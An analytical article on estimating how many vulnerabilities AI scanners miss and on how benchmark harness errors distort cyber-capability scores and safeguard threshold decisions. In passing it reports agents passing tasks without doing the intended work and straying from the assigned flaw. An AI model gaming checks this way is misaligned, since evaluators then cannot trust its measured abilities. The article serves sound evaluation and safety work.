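
A team can estimate precision by checking a sample of the findings, but recall also depends on the unreported vulnerabilities, which the team can't sample. A model that finds 40 vulnerabilities may have found 80% of 50 or 10% of 400. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) describes the same problem in factories. A factory can use a single inspector's counts to estimate the product of the defect rate and the inspector's detection rate, but not either rate separately.

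How much a scan is worth depends on the total number of vulnerabilities, which is unknown. In a USENIX column (2015), Dan Geer considers whether vulnerabilities are dense or sparse. Fixing one vulnerability makes a product noticeably safer if it has six, but not if it has six thousand.

Published recall figures replace the unknown total with something countable, and each replacement changes what the figure measures:

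| Denominator | What the rate measures |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities that people found earlier | How well the model finds flaws that other methods can find |
| Planted vulnerabilities | How well it finds flaws that someone thought to plant |
| Everything that several models found | Its share of the pool, which is usually higher than its recall |
| One tool's findings | How far it agrees with that tool |

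### Vulnerabilities that people found earlier

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested three models on past vulnerabilities in Airbnb's own code. The vulnerabilities came from outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's engineers. In 40 cases, the model reviewed the pull request (a proposed code change) that had introduced the vulnerability. In 49 cases, it searched the code as it stood just before the fix. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on the model's findings would have largely fixed the known vulnerability. These are the discovery rates after one round of automatic prompt revision, with 95% intervals:

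| Model | Pull requests (40) | Existing code (49) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% (42% to 72%) | 67% (53% to 79%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% (18% to 45%) | 69% (56% to 81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% (9% to 32%) | 45% (32% to 59%) |

With so few cases, small differences mean little. Sonnet's score on existing code fell from 71% before the revision to 69% after it, a difference of one case.

These rates are probably higher than recall on unknown vulnerabilities would be, for several reasons. All the cases are flaws that somebody had already found. For the existing-code test, the researchers kept a case only if a language model, given the flaw's description, could clearly recognise the flaw in the old code and see that it was gone from the fixed code. This removed flaws that a model can't recognise even when told about them. The agent then started from a list of modified files, presumably the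 ones that the fix changed, which would be a strong hint about where to look. The model that revised the prompts had also read the descriptions of the vulnerabilities that the agents missed, and the researchers kept no separate cases for a clean test.

GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the models under test, and nobody has checked its verdicts against human labels at scale. Before the prompt revision, it returned "unknown" for seven of Sonnet's 40 pull requests, and the researchers counted these as misses. Sonnet's hit rate was 32%, but it would be 50% if all seven were hits.

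The study does not estimate precision. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri note that a finding that matches no known vulnerability may still be real. Sonnet reported an average of five findings per case on the nine existing-code cases that they describe as its misses. In one of these cases, the known flaw exposed private messages through one part of a service. Sonnet did not find that flaw, but it reported eight findings about missing permission checks in five related parts, and all eight may be real. A model that reported nothing would have received the same score for that case.

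*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* handles the same difficulty by giving a bound. Its tool correctly explained 39 of 50 known vulnerabilities, a recall of 78%, and produced 7.9 findings for each vulnerability it correctly explained. The paper treats 7.9 as an upper limit on the reviewing effort because it counts every unmatched finding as a false alarm. The same reasoning suggests that at least about one finding in eight was correct. The 78% isn't a bound on recall for unknown vulnerabilities, because the tool received the functions that developers later patched and didn't have to find them in a large codebase.

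Known vulnerabilities may also have appeared in a model's training data. To reduce this risk, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used four plugins whose flaws became public between 15 September and 27 October 2025, but the researchers couldn't establish exactly when each model's training data ended.

### Planted vulnerabilities

Planting flaws tells evaluators exactly how many there are to find, and the flaws can be new to every model. DARPA, a US defence research agency, planted bugs in open-source software for its AI Cyber Challenge. According to Galea Curmi and Wilde, the competing systems found most of them, along with 18 real vulnerabilities. The contest could measure recall for the planted bugs but not for the real ones, because nobody knows how many of those the systems missed.

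There is little direct evidence on how closely planted flaws resemble natural ones, but there are reasons to expect differences. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri object that artificial test sets cover generic types, such as SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query), and leave out flaws specific to one organisation, such as misuse of an internal library. A natural flaw in released code has also survived whatever review and testing the project does, while those checks might have caught a planted one. This would make planted flaws easier to find. But the people planting flaws can choose subtle ones, which would be harder to find.

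Recall also depends on how many vulnerabilities each file contains. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files with one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities each. On C code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities when there was one per file and 39% when there were nine. The models tended to stop after reporting a few problems. These models are old, and newer ones may report more before stopping, but a test with many flaws per file could still understate recall on ordinary code.

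A team can also use planted flaws to estimate the total number of natural ones. Suppose it plants 50 flaws, and a model finds 40 of them plus 24 natural ones. If the model finds natural flaws at the same 80% rate as planted ones, there are 24 / 0.8 = 30 natural flaws. If it finds only 40% of natural flaws, there are 60. The estimate therefore depends on how hard natural flaws are to find compared with planted ones, which nobody has measured.

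### Pooling the findings of many models

Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 configurations, each a model with its supporting software, twice on a production codebase whose vulnerabilities weren't public. After merging duplicates and confirming what remained, they counted 265 distinct vulnerabilities across the 48 runs. The most productive configuration, which used GLM-5.3, found 160 (60%) of them in its two runs.

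That 60% is GLM-5.3's share of the vulnerabilities the pool found, and its recall is lower because the pool missed some. The researchers' full list contains 65 confirmed findings that no main run had counted. These include both security flaws and ordinary bugs, and the paper doesn't give the split. If all 65 were security flaws, GLM-5.3's share would fall to 48%.

At least 27 of the 65 were false rejections, meaning that a model had reported them and then dismissed them on re-examination. In the 24 runs where the researchers studied such dismissals, the models kept 3,979 real findings (counting each run separately) and dismissed 455. This self-check therefore had a sensitivity of about 90%, ranging from 77% to 98% for individual models. Differences in recall between models thus partly reflect how strictly each model checks its own findings.

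Other vulnerabilities could not enter the pool. A simple pattern search first selected about 150 files, and the models investigated only those. A new finding also needed a working proof to count as confirmed, so if the team couldn't demonstrate a real flaw in isolation, they left it out of the 265 and counted it as a false report. Adding more models to the same process would not fix either problem.

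### One tool as the reference

Snyk, a security company, sells a code scanner called Snyk Code. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) compares five configurations of Claude models with this scanner on ten small JavaScript projects. The reference set is the 44 findings that Snyk Code itself reported, so Snyk Code scores 100% for both precision and recall. In medicine this is called incorporation bias, because the test being evaluated is part of its own reference standard. Tal and colleagues acknowledge that the reference would be circular if read as the truth, and describe their scores as measures of agreement.

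The highest recall for a Claude configuration was 81%, meaning that it reported 81% of Snyk Code's findings. Two findings counted as a match if they were the same type of vulnerability, even if they were in different places in the code.

When all the model runs disagree with the reference set, the reference set can be either wrong or right. In one project, a function builds a database command by inserting a value without checking it. All 25 model runs reported this as SQL injection, but Snyk Code didn't. Tal and colleagues think the models are probably right, but the scoring counts their reports as 25 false findings and doesn't count a miss by Snyk Code. In another project, all 25 runs reported SQL injection in a mock function that only prints the command, and Snyk Code correctly reported nothing.

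### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many vulnerabilities were missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what fraction of a second catch is marked. If half are marked, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

For vulnerabilities, the two catches are two lists of findings. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the number of vulnerabilities on each list and *k* the number on both. The second list contains *k* of the *n*₁ vulnerabilities on the first, so its recall on those is *k* / *n*₁. If its recall is the same on all *N* vulnerabilities in the code, then *n*₂ / *N* = *k* / *n*₁, which gives

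*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *k*

This simple estimate tends to be too high when the counts are small, and it is infinite when the lists don't overlap. Chapman's version corrects for this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*k* + 1) − 1

Suppose one list has 60 vulnerabilities, the other has 50, and 30 are on both. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 61 × 51 / 31 − 1, or about 99. Together the lists contain 80 different vulnerabilities, so about 19 are missing from both. The estimated recall is 60 / 99 = 61% for the first list, 51% for the second and 81% for the two together. The usual variance formula gives a 95% interval of 84 to 115 for the total.

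### What harness errors do to the estimate

Now add 10 false findings to each list, with none of them on both. The lists grow to 70 and 60 while the overlap stays at 30, and the estimated total rises to 71 × 61 / 31 − 1, or about 139. Twenty false findings have added 40 imaginary vulnerabilities to the estimate, because the formula treats the lack of overlap as a sign of a large hidden population. In general, unmatched false findings multiply the simple estimate by

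1 / (precision of list 1 × precision of list 2)

If half of each list is false, the estimate is four times what it should be. False findings that appear on both lists distort the estimate less, because they also increase the overlap. If the same 10 false findings were on both lists, the estimate would be only 105.

False rejections behave differently. Suppose a harness checks each list separately and accepts each true finding with a probability of 80%, independently each time. On average the lists shrink to 48 and 40. A shared vulnerability has to pass twice, so the overlap shrinks to 30 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 19.2. Chapman's formula gives about 98, almost the same as before, because the losses cancel:

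(0.8 × *n*₁)(0.8 × *n*₂) / (0.8 × 0.8 × *k*) = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *k*

The cost is a wider interval, about 75 to 122.

The losses cancel only if the harness is equally likely to reject any true finding. Suppose the code contains 100 vulnerabilities, of which 20 are logic flaws, and the harness accepts only memory errors. If each model is equally likely to find either kind, the lists shrink to 48 and 40, as before, but the overlap is now 24. The estimate drops to 79 because it omits the logic flaws. Estimated recall looks just as good as it did without the harness, so this method can miss a whole class of vulnerability without any sign of it in the results.

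Matching errors also change the estimate. If the team fails to notice that 5 of the 30 shared vulnerabilities are the same, the estimate rises from 99 to 119. If it wrongly merges 5 pairs of different vulnerabilities, the estimate falls to 85. Galea Curmi and Wilde call this kind of matching the hardest part of scaling up their study, because models describe the same flaw in different words and sometimes combine several flaws in one report.

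Gadrich and Katriel offer a way around matching. Two inspectors examine the same batch of items, and the analyst uses only how many defects each inspector found in each item:

defects per item = (average count of inspector 1 × average count of inspector 2) / covariance of the two counts

The covariance measures how strongly the two counts rise and fall together. If both inspectors are good, both will report many defects for bad items and few for sound ones. A team could apply the method to two models by treating files as the items, without matching any findings. But the method assumes that defects fall on items at random. If some files are much worse than others, as is likely in software, the covariance is too large and the estimated total too low. The method also needs plenty of data. In simulations with 100 items and an average of 10 defects in each, the standard deviation of the estimate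 was about 2.5 defects per item.

### When the lists share blind spots

The derivation relies on the second list having the same recall for vulnerabilities on the first list as for those not on it. Two runs of one model are unlikely to meet this condition, because a vulnerability that is easy for the first run to find is usually easy for the second.

Suppose half of 100 vulnerabilities are easy to find and half are hard. Each run has a 90% chance of finding any given easy one and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each run finds 50, and two runs have 50 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.01 = 41 findings in common. Chapman's estimate of the total is 61, with a margin of about 3 either way. Together the two runs find 59 different vulnerabilities, so the estimate implies that they missed only two, when they actually missed 41.

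The study by Galea Curmi and Wilde makes it possible to see how large this error is in practice. They publish the overlap between the two runs of each configuration, from which Chapman's formula gives a total. The pooled count of 265 confirmed flaws is a minimum for the true total:

| Configuration | Run 1 | Run 2 | In both | In either | Estimated total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 160 | 178 (166 to 190) |
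| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 82 | 62 | 111 | 120 (112 to 128) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 23 (23 to 23) |

The estimates for all 24 configurations are too low, and GLM-5.3's is the highest. Gemma, the smallest of the three models, gives the most misleading result. Its second run repeated everything from the first. The formula can't distinguish this consistency from completeness, so it gives a total of exactly 23 vulnerabilities in the codebase, all found by Gemma.

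An odds ratio can describe how strong the dependence is. It compares the odds that the second run finds a vulnerability that the first run found with the odds that it finds one that the first run missed. With independent runs it is 1. For a given odds ratio,

number missed by both = odds ratio × (only in list 1) × (only in list 2) / (in both)

In the example with lists of 60 and 50, this gives 20 missed vulnerabilities if the odds ratio is 1, 40 if it is 2 and 100 if it is 5. The odds ratio must be about 16 for GPT-5.5's two runs to be consistent with 265 vulnerabilities, and higher if the pool is incomplete. A team that relies on two runs alone can't estimate the odds ratio, so it should report the total for a range of ratios.

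The obvious remedy is to use lists from sources that fail for different reasons. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this on another problem, counting the actions of AI agents when every log has gaps. When the estimate used two logs that the same outage could interrupt, its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Theodoro then added a different kind of evidence, the state of the system after the agent had finished, and the interval contained the true number in 269 of the same 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. In other experiments the method failed when records were hard to match or when some actions left no individual record, and the estimates showed no sign of these failures.

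A vulnerability team might therefore compare a model's findings with those from fuzzing or outside researchers, rather than those from a second run of the same model. Using a different model for the comparison may help less than expected. In the Airbnb study, all three models consistently missed the same four types of vulnerability, including flaws in business logic and known flaws in outside libraries. Such vulnerabilities would be missing from every model's list and from any total estimated from those lists.

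Sources can also be too different, which makes the estimate too high. Suppose the code contains 50 permission flaws and 50 memory errors, and each list comes from a search for one of the two types. Each search finds 80% of the type it looks for and 10% of the other. Each list then has 45 vulnerabilities, but only 8 are on both, so the estimate is about 234 when the true total is 100.

This could be a problem for *VSAT* (2026), a preprint by Hirashima that applies capture-recapture to security audits by language models. According to Theodoro, the method treats each of several audit "lenses" as one list. The estimated total could be too high if the lenses direct the model to different types of flaw, or too low if they are mostly different wordings of the same request to the same model. The two errors might cancel, but a team could find that out only by comparing the estimate with a known total.

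### The chance that the next finding is new

Fuzzing has a related method that doesn't try to count what is missing. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be something new. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who credited it to Alan Turing. If *n* observations include *s* types that have appeared exactly once, the estimate is

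probability that the next observation is of a new type = *s* / *n*

If many bugs have appeared only once, there are probably many more to find, but if every bug has appeared repeatedly, new ones are rare. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs, the estimated chance that the next observation would be a new bug averaged 29% after 25 observations, and the true chance averaged 28%. After 100 observations, both were about 0.6%. On average the estimate is slightly too high, which is the safer error for someone deciding whether to stop looking.

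Marcel Böhme introduced this method to fuzzing, where each bug is a species and each input is an observation. It suits fuzzing because a fuzzer makes an enormous number of attempts with the same random generator. It also doesn't assume that every bug is equally easy to find, an assumption that undermines capture-recapture with two runs of one model. However, it estimates the probability that the next observation reveals a new bug, rather than the number of bugs that remain. A probability of 1% could mean one remaining bug that appears in about one observation in a hundred, or a thousand bugs that are each far rarer.

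The method depends on repeat findings, which most vulnerability programmes remove. If a ledger lists each vulnerability only once, all the entries are singletons and the estimate is always 100%. Before merging duplicates, a team using the method has to record how many times each vulnerability was found.

False findings can distort this estimate too. Tal and colleagues ran each Claude configuration five times on every project and counted how often each finding recurred. Of 161 distinct findings outside the Snyk reference set, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs. Those 161 findings account for 355 reports, so the estimated chance that the next such report is new is 80 / 355, or 23%. For findings that matched the reference set, the chance is at most 3.5%, because 134 of 158 appeared in all five runs. The one-off findings may include both real vulnerabilities that the models rarely detect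 and mistakes, so the 23% could mean that many vulnerabilities remain to be found or only that the models keep producing new false findings. A small difference in the reported line number would also make a repeated finding look new.

Confirmed findings from many configurations give a clearer result. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, only one of the 24 configurations found 38 of the 265 security flaws, a different one in some cases. Applying the same reasoning to whole configurations suggests that a similar 25th would add about 38 / 24 new flaws, or between one and two. The 24 configurations therefore seem to have found nearly everything that such models can find under this process.

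Many vulnerabilities may remain even if the estimate is low, because it covers only the next draw from the same source, which here means the same 150 files, similar prompts and the same requirement for a working proof. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make a similar point about fuzzing, where the result depends on how the fuzzer generates inputs, not on how people use the software. An attacker who searches the other files or uses a different method is drawing from another source, so the estimate doesn't limit what that attacker might find.

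## What harness error does to capability evaluations

AI laboratories and governments use the same kinds of harness to measure what a model can do. They give the model a series of tasks, such as reproducing known vulnerabilities or breaking into a practice network, and count how many attempts the harness accepts. People use the resulting score to rank models and to decide whether a model needs special safeguards before release.

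### From an accepted attempt to a capability

Getting from "the harness accepted this" to "the model can do this" takes four premises, and each can fail in its own way:

| Premise | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| The harness accepted the attempt, so the attempt met the target condition | False acceptance |
| The attempt met the target condition, so the model did the work | Help from the test setup, or a way around the task |
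| The model did the work once, so it can do it again | Luck, especially over many attempts |
| The model can do these tasks, so it can do similar ones elsewhere | Tasks that differ from real targets |

Agents sometimes pass a task without doing what the evaluators intended, so a pass doesn't always demonstrate the intended capability, even when the harness judges the result correctly. A model may also be capable of a task even though the harness rejected all its attempts, because the harness may reject true successes, the test environment may be broken or the model may have run out of time.

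*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain, from score to capability, to real-world usefulness, to safe deployment. One break it cites is in SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, where project maintainers would have declined to merge half of the solutions that passed the tests.

How much a false acceptance matters depends on the claim being made about the model. The 89 accepted CyberGym inputs that triggered the wrong defect are errors if the claim is that the model can reproduce a specific vulnerability, but they are fair evidence that it can find ways to crash programs.

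### Repeated attempts

Evaluators often give a model several attempts at each task and count the task as solved if the harness accepts any of them. Every attempt is then another chance for a false acceptance. If *f* is the chance that the harness accepts an attempt at a task the model can't do, the chance of at least one false success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With *f* at 1%, this is 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred.

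Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at 50 of them and can't do the other 50 at all. The harness makes no mistakes on the first 50 and accepts 1% of the attempts at the others. On average, the results are:

| Attempts per task | Tasks really solved | False successes | Score | Share of the score that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.5 | 16% | 3% |
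| 10 | 48.6 | 4.8 | 53% | 9% |
| 100 | 50 | 31.7 | 82% | 39% |

The first few extra attempts are useful because they show that the model can do nearly all of the 50 feasible tasks. Going from ten attempts to a hundred adds 1.4 true successes and 27 false ones.

The 63% figure also depends on every impossible task having the same 1% risk. If the harness accepts no wrong attempts on nine tasks in ten but accepts 10% of them on the tenth, the average risk is still 1%, but after a hundred attempts only about 10% of the impossible tasks have a false success. Harness errors tend to cluster like this. In CyberGym, they were far more common in tasks with flawed materials.

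Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made the argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by retrying until a check passed. They generated at least 200 solutions per task for the programming benchmark HumanEval, kept those that passed its standard tests, and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. Among the solutions they kept, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, mostly on tasks whose standard tests were poor.

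The limit follows from arithmetic. If each attempt at a task has a probability *t* of being a true success and *f* of being a false one that the harness accepts, then the first accepted attempt is a true success with probability *t* / (*t* + *f*). This holds however many attempts the model gets. If a strong model is right more often than that on its first try, the weak model can't catch up by retrying. When Stroebl and his co-authors also subtracted a penalty for each false success, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. Their models, such as GPT-4o, are out of date, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the model.

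Newer figures come from Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*. In this benchmark, an agent receives a compiled program before and after a security fix, without source code. It has to produce an input that triggers the repaired flaw, and separately break into a running copy of the old version and retrieve a secret. The researchers ran OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 three times on each of 20 tasks:

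| Attempts | Flaw triggered | Secret retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 12% |
| 2 | 83% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 25% |

The benchmark's rules require people to read the logs behind each retrieved secret, so the rise in the last column is probably real. An automatic comparison of the two versions decides whether a flaw was triggered, so false acceptances could account for some of the rise in triggered flaws.

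Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports both kinds of score. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges "at least once", a count that more attempts can raise but not lower. On another set of tasks, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. False acceptances can inflate an average too, but the inflation doesn't grow with more attempts.

Measuring whether a model succeeds "at least once" is still reasonable, because attackers can retry too. But an attacker's real target shows whether the attack worked, so only true successes count. An evaluator can also count only true successes by having an expert read the accepted attempts, which takes little time if the harness accepted one attempt in a hundred. A team without an expert could require several acceptances instead of one. With *f* at 1%, the chance of five or more false acceptances in a hundred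 attempts is only 0.3%, unless the model keeps repeating the same mistake.

If the harness is the only check, *f* must be below about 0.05% to keep the risk of a false success below 5% across 100 attempts. Showing that a harness meets this standard would take roughly 5,800 wrong attempts without a single false acceptance.

### When the weaker model scores higher

A harness that is better than chance and has the same error rates for two models shrinks the gap between their scores but can't reverse their order. The measured gap is the real gap multiplied by Youden's index, so with the CyberGym harness a real lead of 5 points would appear as about 3.

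Unequal error rates can reverse the order. Suppose the harness accepts all true successes, but falsely accepts more of one model's wrong attempts than of the other's:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks really solved | 60% | 55% |
| Wrong attempts that the harness accepts | 10% | 30% |
| Score | 64% | 68.5% |

Model A's true success rate is 5 points higher than model B's, but its measured rate is 4.5 points lower. The measured ranking reverses once the harness accepts more than 20% of model B's wrong attempts.

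Stroebl and colleagues report results suggesting that weaker models usually gain more from false acceptances, and they warn that benchmarks with poor tests may give misleading comparisons. But a strong model can gain too. In several CyberBinGym runs, Codex judged the repaired flaw too weak to exploit and deliberately looked for a different one. If a benchmark asks for one particular vulnerability, a model that explores like this may trigger more of the wrong defects. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to guess, which is another reason to measure error rates separately for each model.

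False rejections can also change a ranking. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the 16% is relative, a model that actually solves 60% of the tasks would score about 50% and rank below one that solves 55% and never triggers the bug.

### Scores near the ceiling

As models improve, harness errors make up a larger share of their recorded failures. Suppose a harness accepts 95% of true successes and 40% of wrong attempts. A model that really solves 50 of 100 tasks gets an average of 32.5 rejections, of which 2.5 are false. A model that solves 99 gets between five and six, and nearly 90% of them are false, so a study of its failures would mostly examine harness errors.

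Another model that solves 97 tasks would score 93.4% with this harness, and the better model would score 94.5%. If the harness accepted 96.5% of the weaker model's true successes instead of 95%, the weaker model would score 94.8% and rank higher. Real errors are easily large enough to reverse such a ranking. The CyberGym audit lowered one model's pass rate by 6.5 points, while the best two agents in CyberBinGym were 3 points apart, triggering the flaw in 88 and 85 of 100 tasks.

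A harness can also cap scores well below 100%. The clean-exit rule in *SEC-bench Pro* accepted 47% of true successes on Linux kernel tasks, so an agent that solved every task would have scored about 47%. If scores levelled off there, readers could mistake the cap for a limit of the models.

A benchmark with a good harness can also reach its ceiling. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave models 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine and measured how far each model got towards running code of its own choosing. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview ran such code on 18 of them, and none of the eight publicly available models did so on any in the standard setup.

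GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100%. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months because the original no longer separates models. This drop could occur without harness error, since the newer flaws may be harder or the model may have seen the older ones in training. But once capable models all score close to 100% on the original, harness errors could easily account for any differences between them.

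### When the agent sees the verdicts

In some evaluations, the agent can submit repeatedly and see each verdict. Suppose every attempt at a task has a 5% chance of truly succeeding and a 5% chance of failing but being accepted by the harness. An agent that made 50 attempts regardless of the verdicts would produce at least one true success 92% of the time. An agent that stops at the first acceptance ends with a true success only 50% of the time, although the harness records a success in more than 99% of runs. False acceptances inflate the score and also stop the agent before it finds solutions it could have found with more attempts.

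False rejections can lead an agent to abandon the right answer. If the harness rejects a correct input because the patch is incomplete, the agent may conclude that it has the wrong vulnerability and start looking for another.

CyberBinGym gives a rough idea of how useful good feedback is. On 20 tasks, giving Codex the repaired version of the program as well as the vulnerable one raised the share of flaws it triggered from 55% to 90%, and the share of secrets it retrieved from 10% to 25%. With both versions, an agent can run nearly the same test as the harness before submitting an input. But much of the gain may come from seeing what the fix changed rather than from the extra test.

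Wijayadi and colleagues emphasise that unsuccessful agents often held on to a hypothesis after the program's behaviour had contradicted it. In a PDF library, for example, the Kimi agent pursued a flaw in font processing that ordinary input never reaches, while Codex found another flaw and exploited it. These failures show that agents can ignore correct feedback, but CyberBinGym doesn't show how often wrong feedback misleads them.

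### Fresh challenges in ExploitBench

ExploitBench lets an agent request any number of verdicts within a budget of 300 turns, and the agent keeps every success even if later submissions fail. With an ordinary harness, this would make false successes more likely. Lee and Brumley reduce the risk by making the test hard to pass by accident.

They divide exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the program. To check whether an agent can read memory that should be out of bounds, the harness writes a random 32-bit number at some location, calls the agent's function with that location, and checks whether the function returns the number. A blind guess has about a one in four billion chance of being right. The number is a planted secret like the one in Dolan-Gavitt's harnesses, generated anew for each check.

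The harness also repeats the check several times with memory arranged differently, so a function that relies on a fixed address fails. It runs every submission on its own untouched copies of the program and reports the result through a separate channel, so printing the right answer doesn't help. The agent learns only which steps it has passed.

Requiring each submission to pass several rounds keeps out false successes, and allowing several submissions recovers most of the true successes that the rounds reject. Suppose, for illustration, that a submission has to pass five rounds. A worthless function that passes one round 10% of the time passes all five 0.001% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 50 submissions passes is 0.05%. With a single round per submission, that chance would be over 99%. A genuine but unreliable technique that works 80% of the time passes all five rounds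 in 33% of submissions, and its chance of passing at least once in five submissions is 86%.

This works only against errors that vary from one round to the next, because a mistake in the check itself would recur in every round.

The random challenges also don't cover every step, though the steps that matter most for security have the stronger checks. ExploitBench decides whether an agent has triggered the vulnerability at all by comparing the vulnerable and fixed versions, much as CyberGym does. Suppose each submission hits an unrelated bug that crashes either version 5% of the time. If the harness ran each version once per submission, each submission would have a 4.75% chance of crashing the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. After 50 submissions, the chance of at least one false success would be 91%.

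### Scores that are too low

Many faults in an evaluation make a model look less capable than it is. Kirgis and colleagues cite findings that adding missing tools frequently improves performance by more than 10%, and that errors in using tools account for more than 50% of failed tasks in some evaluations. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, overly strict limits on acceptable answers led to a 17% underestimate for one model. Evaluators also commonly score a refusal as a failure, although a model that declines a task may be able to do it.

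More attempts help only if the fault is random. A harness that rejects half of all true successes by chance will still accept at least one of five true successes 97% of the time. But if the environment lacks a program that the task requires, every attempt fails for the same reason, so a hundred failures are no better evidence than one that the model can't do the task.

False rejections lower a score more when it requires a model to succeed on every attempt. If a harness rejects 10% of true successes at random, a model that never fails would pass all five of five attempts only 59% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service agents that can be scored this way, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the measured performance of leading agents by nearly 50%.

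The software around a model also affects its results. On one ExploitBench vulnerability, GPT-5.5 reached full code execution with OpenAI's own command-line tool but not with the benchmark's standard one, though this single case could be luck. Time limits can also distort comparisons between models. According to Lee and Brumley, a two-hour limit in ExploitGym, a similar benchmark, gave some models about eight times as many turns as others, so they limit turns instead.

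Whether a limit like this is a fault depends on the claim being made. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a tight budget undermines a claim about a model's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, but not a claim about what the model can do with that budget. Cyber agents keep improving as they use more computation, so a claim that a model can't do something is meaningful only if the budget is given.

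One safeguard is to run a known solution through the environment before testing any model. The CyberBinGym researchers did this with a reference input for every task and dropped the tasks where it no longer worked as expected. This catches a broken environment, but it can miss a harness that rejects other kinds of valid solution. Finding those wrongly rejected solutions requires reading the logs of failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that log analysis is imperfect, but argue that it provides information that a pass or fail result can't, and costs far less than running more evaluations.

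### Decisions about dangerous capabilities

Some developers and governments set capability thresholds beyond which a model needs special safeguards. Mistakenly restricting a harmless model delays its use and keeps it from defenders who could have benefited, while failing to restrict a dangerous one could contribute to serious attacks.

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss, and *P* the probability that the model is over the threshold. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *F*, and not restricting it has an expected cost of *P* × *M*. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

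*P* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, restriction makes sense once the probability exceeds 10%. People will disagree about how bad each error is, but anyone who thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm should act before the evidence is conclusive.

This also determines which end of an interval to use. Suppose a policy requires safeguards for any model that can do at least 20% of a set of hard tasks, and the harness accepts a model's work on 24 of 100. The harness's sensitivity is between 70% and 95%, and its specificity is between 85% and 95%. Correcting for these errors puts the true share between 11% and 29%, before accounting for sampling error. A decision about whether to release the model without safeguards should use the upper end, and 29% is over the limit. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model for defensive work should use the lower end,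 because the serious mistake in that case is to credit the model with an ability it lacks.

Reviewing the accepted attempts is sometimes enough to show that the model is over the threshold of 20 tasks. If experts read the 24 accepted attempts and confirm 21, the model is over the threshold whatever happened on the other 76 tasks. If they confirm only 12, the model would reach 20 only if the harness wrongly rejected at least eight of the other attempts, so someone has to read those too.

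The objection to using the upper end is that a small evaluation can never show that a model is safe. If a model fails 12 independent runs of a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. Bringing the upper limit below 20% takes 14 failures in a row, or 29 if the harness misses half of all true successes. This would be a serious problem if runs were scarce. When they are cheap, the rule usefully requires a developer with a poor harness to do more runs to show that its model is safe.

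### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results that bear directly on such a threshold. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), this one has no planted route and tests whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path. Any successful attack therefore counts, so the test avoids CyberGym's problem of inputs that trigger the wrong flaw.

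Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

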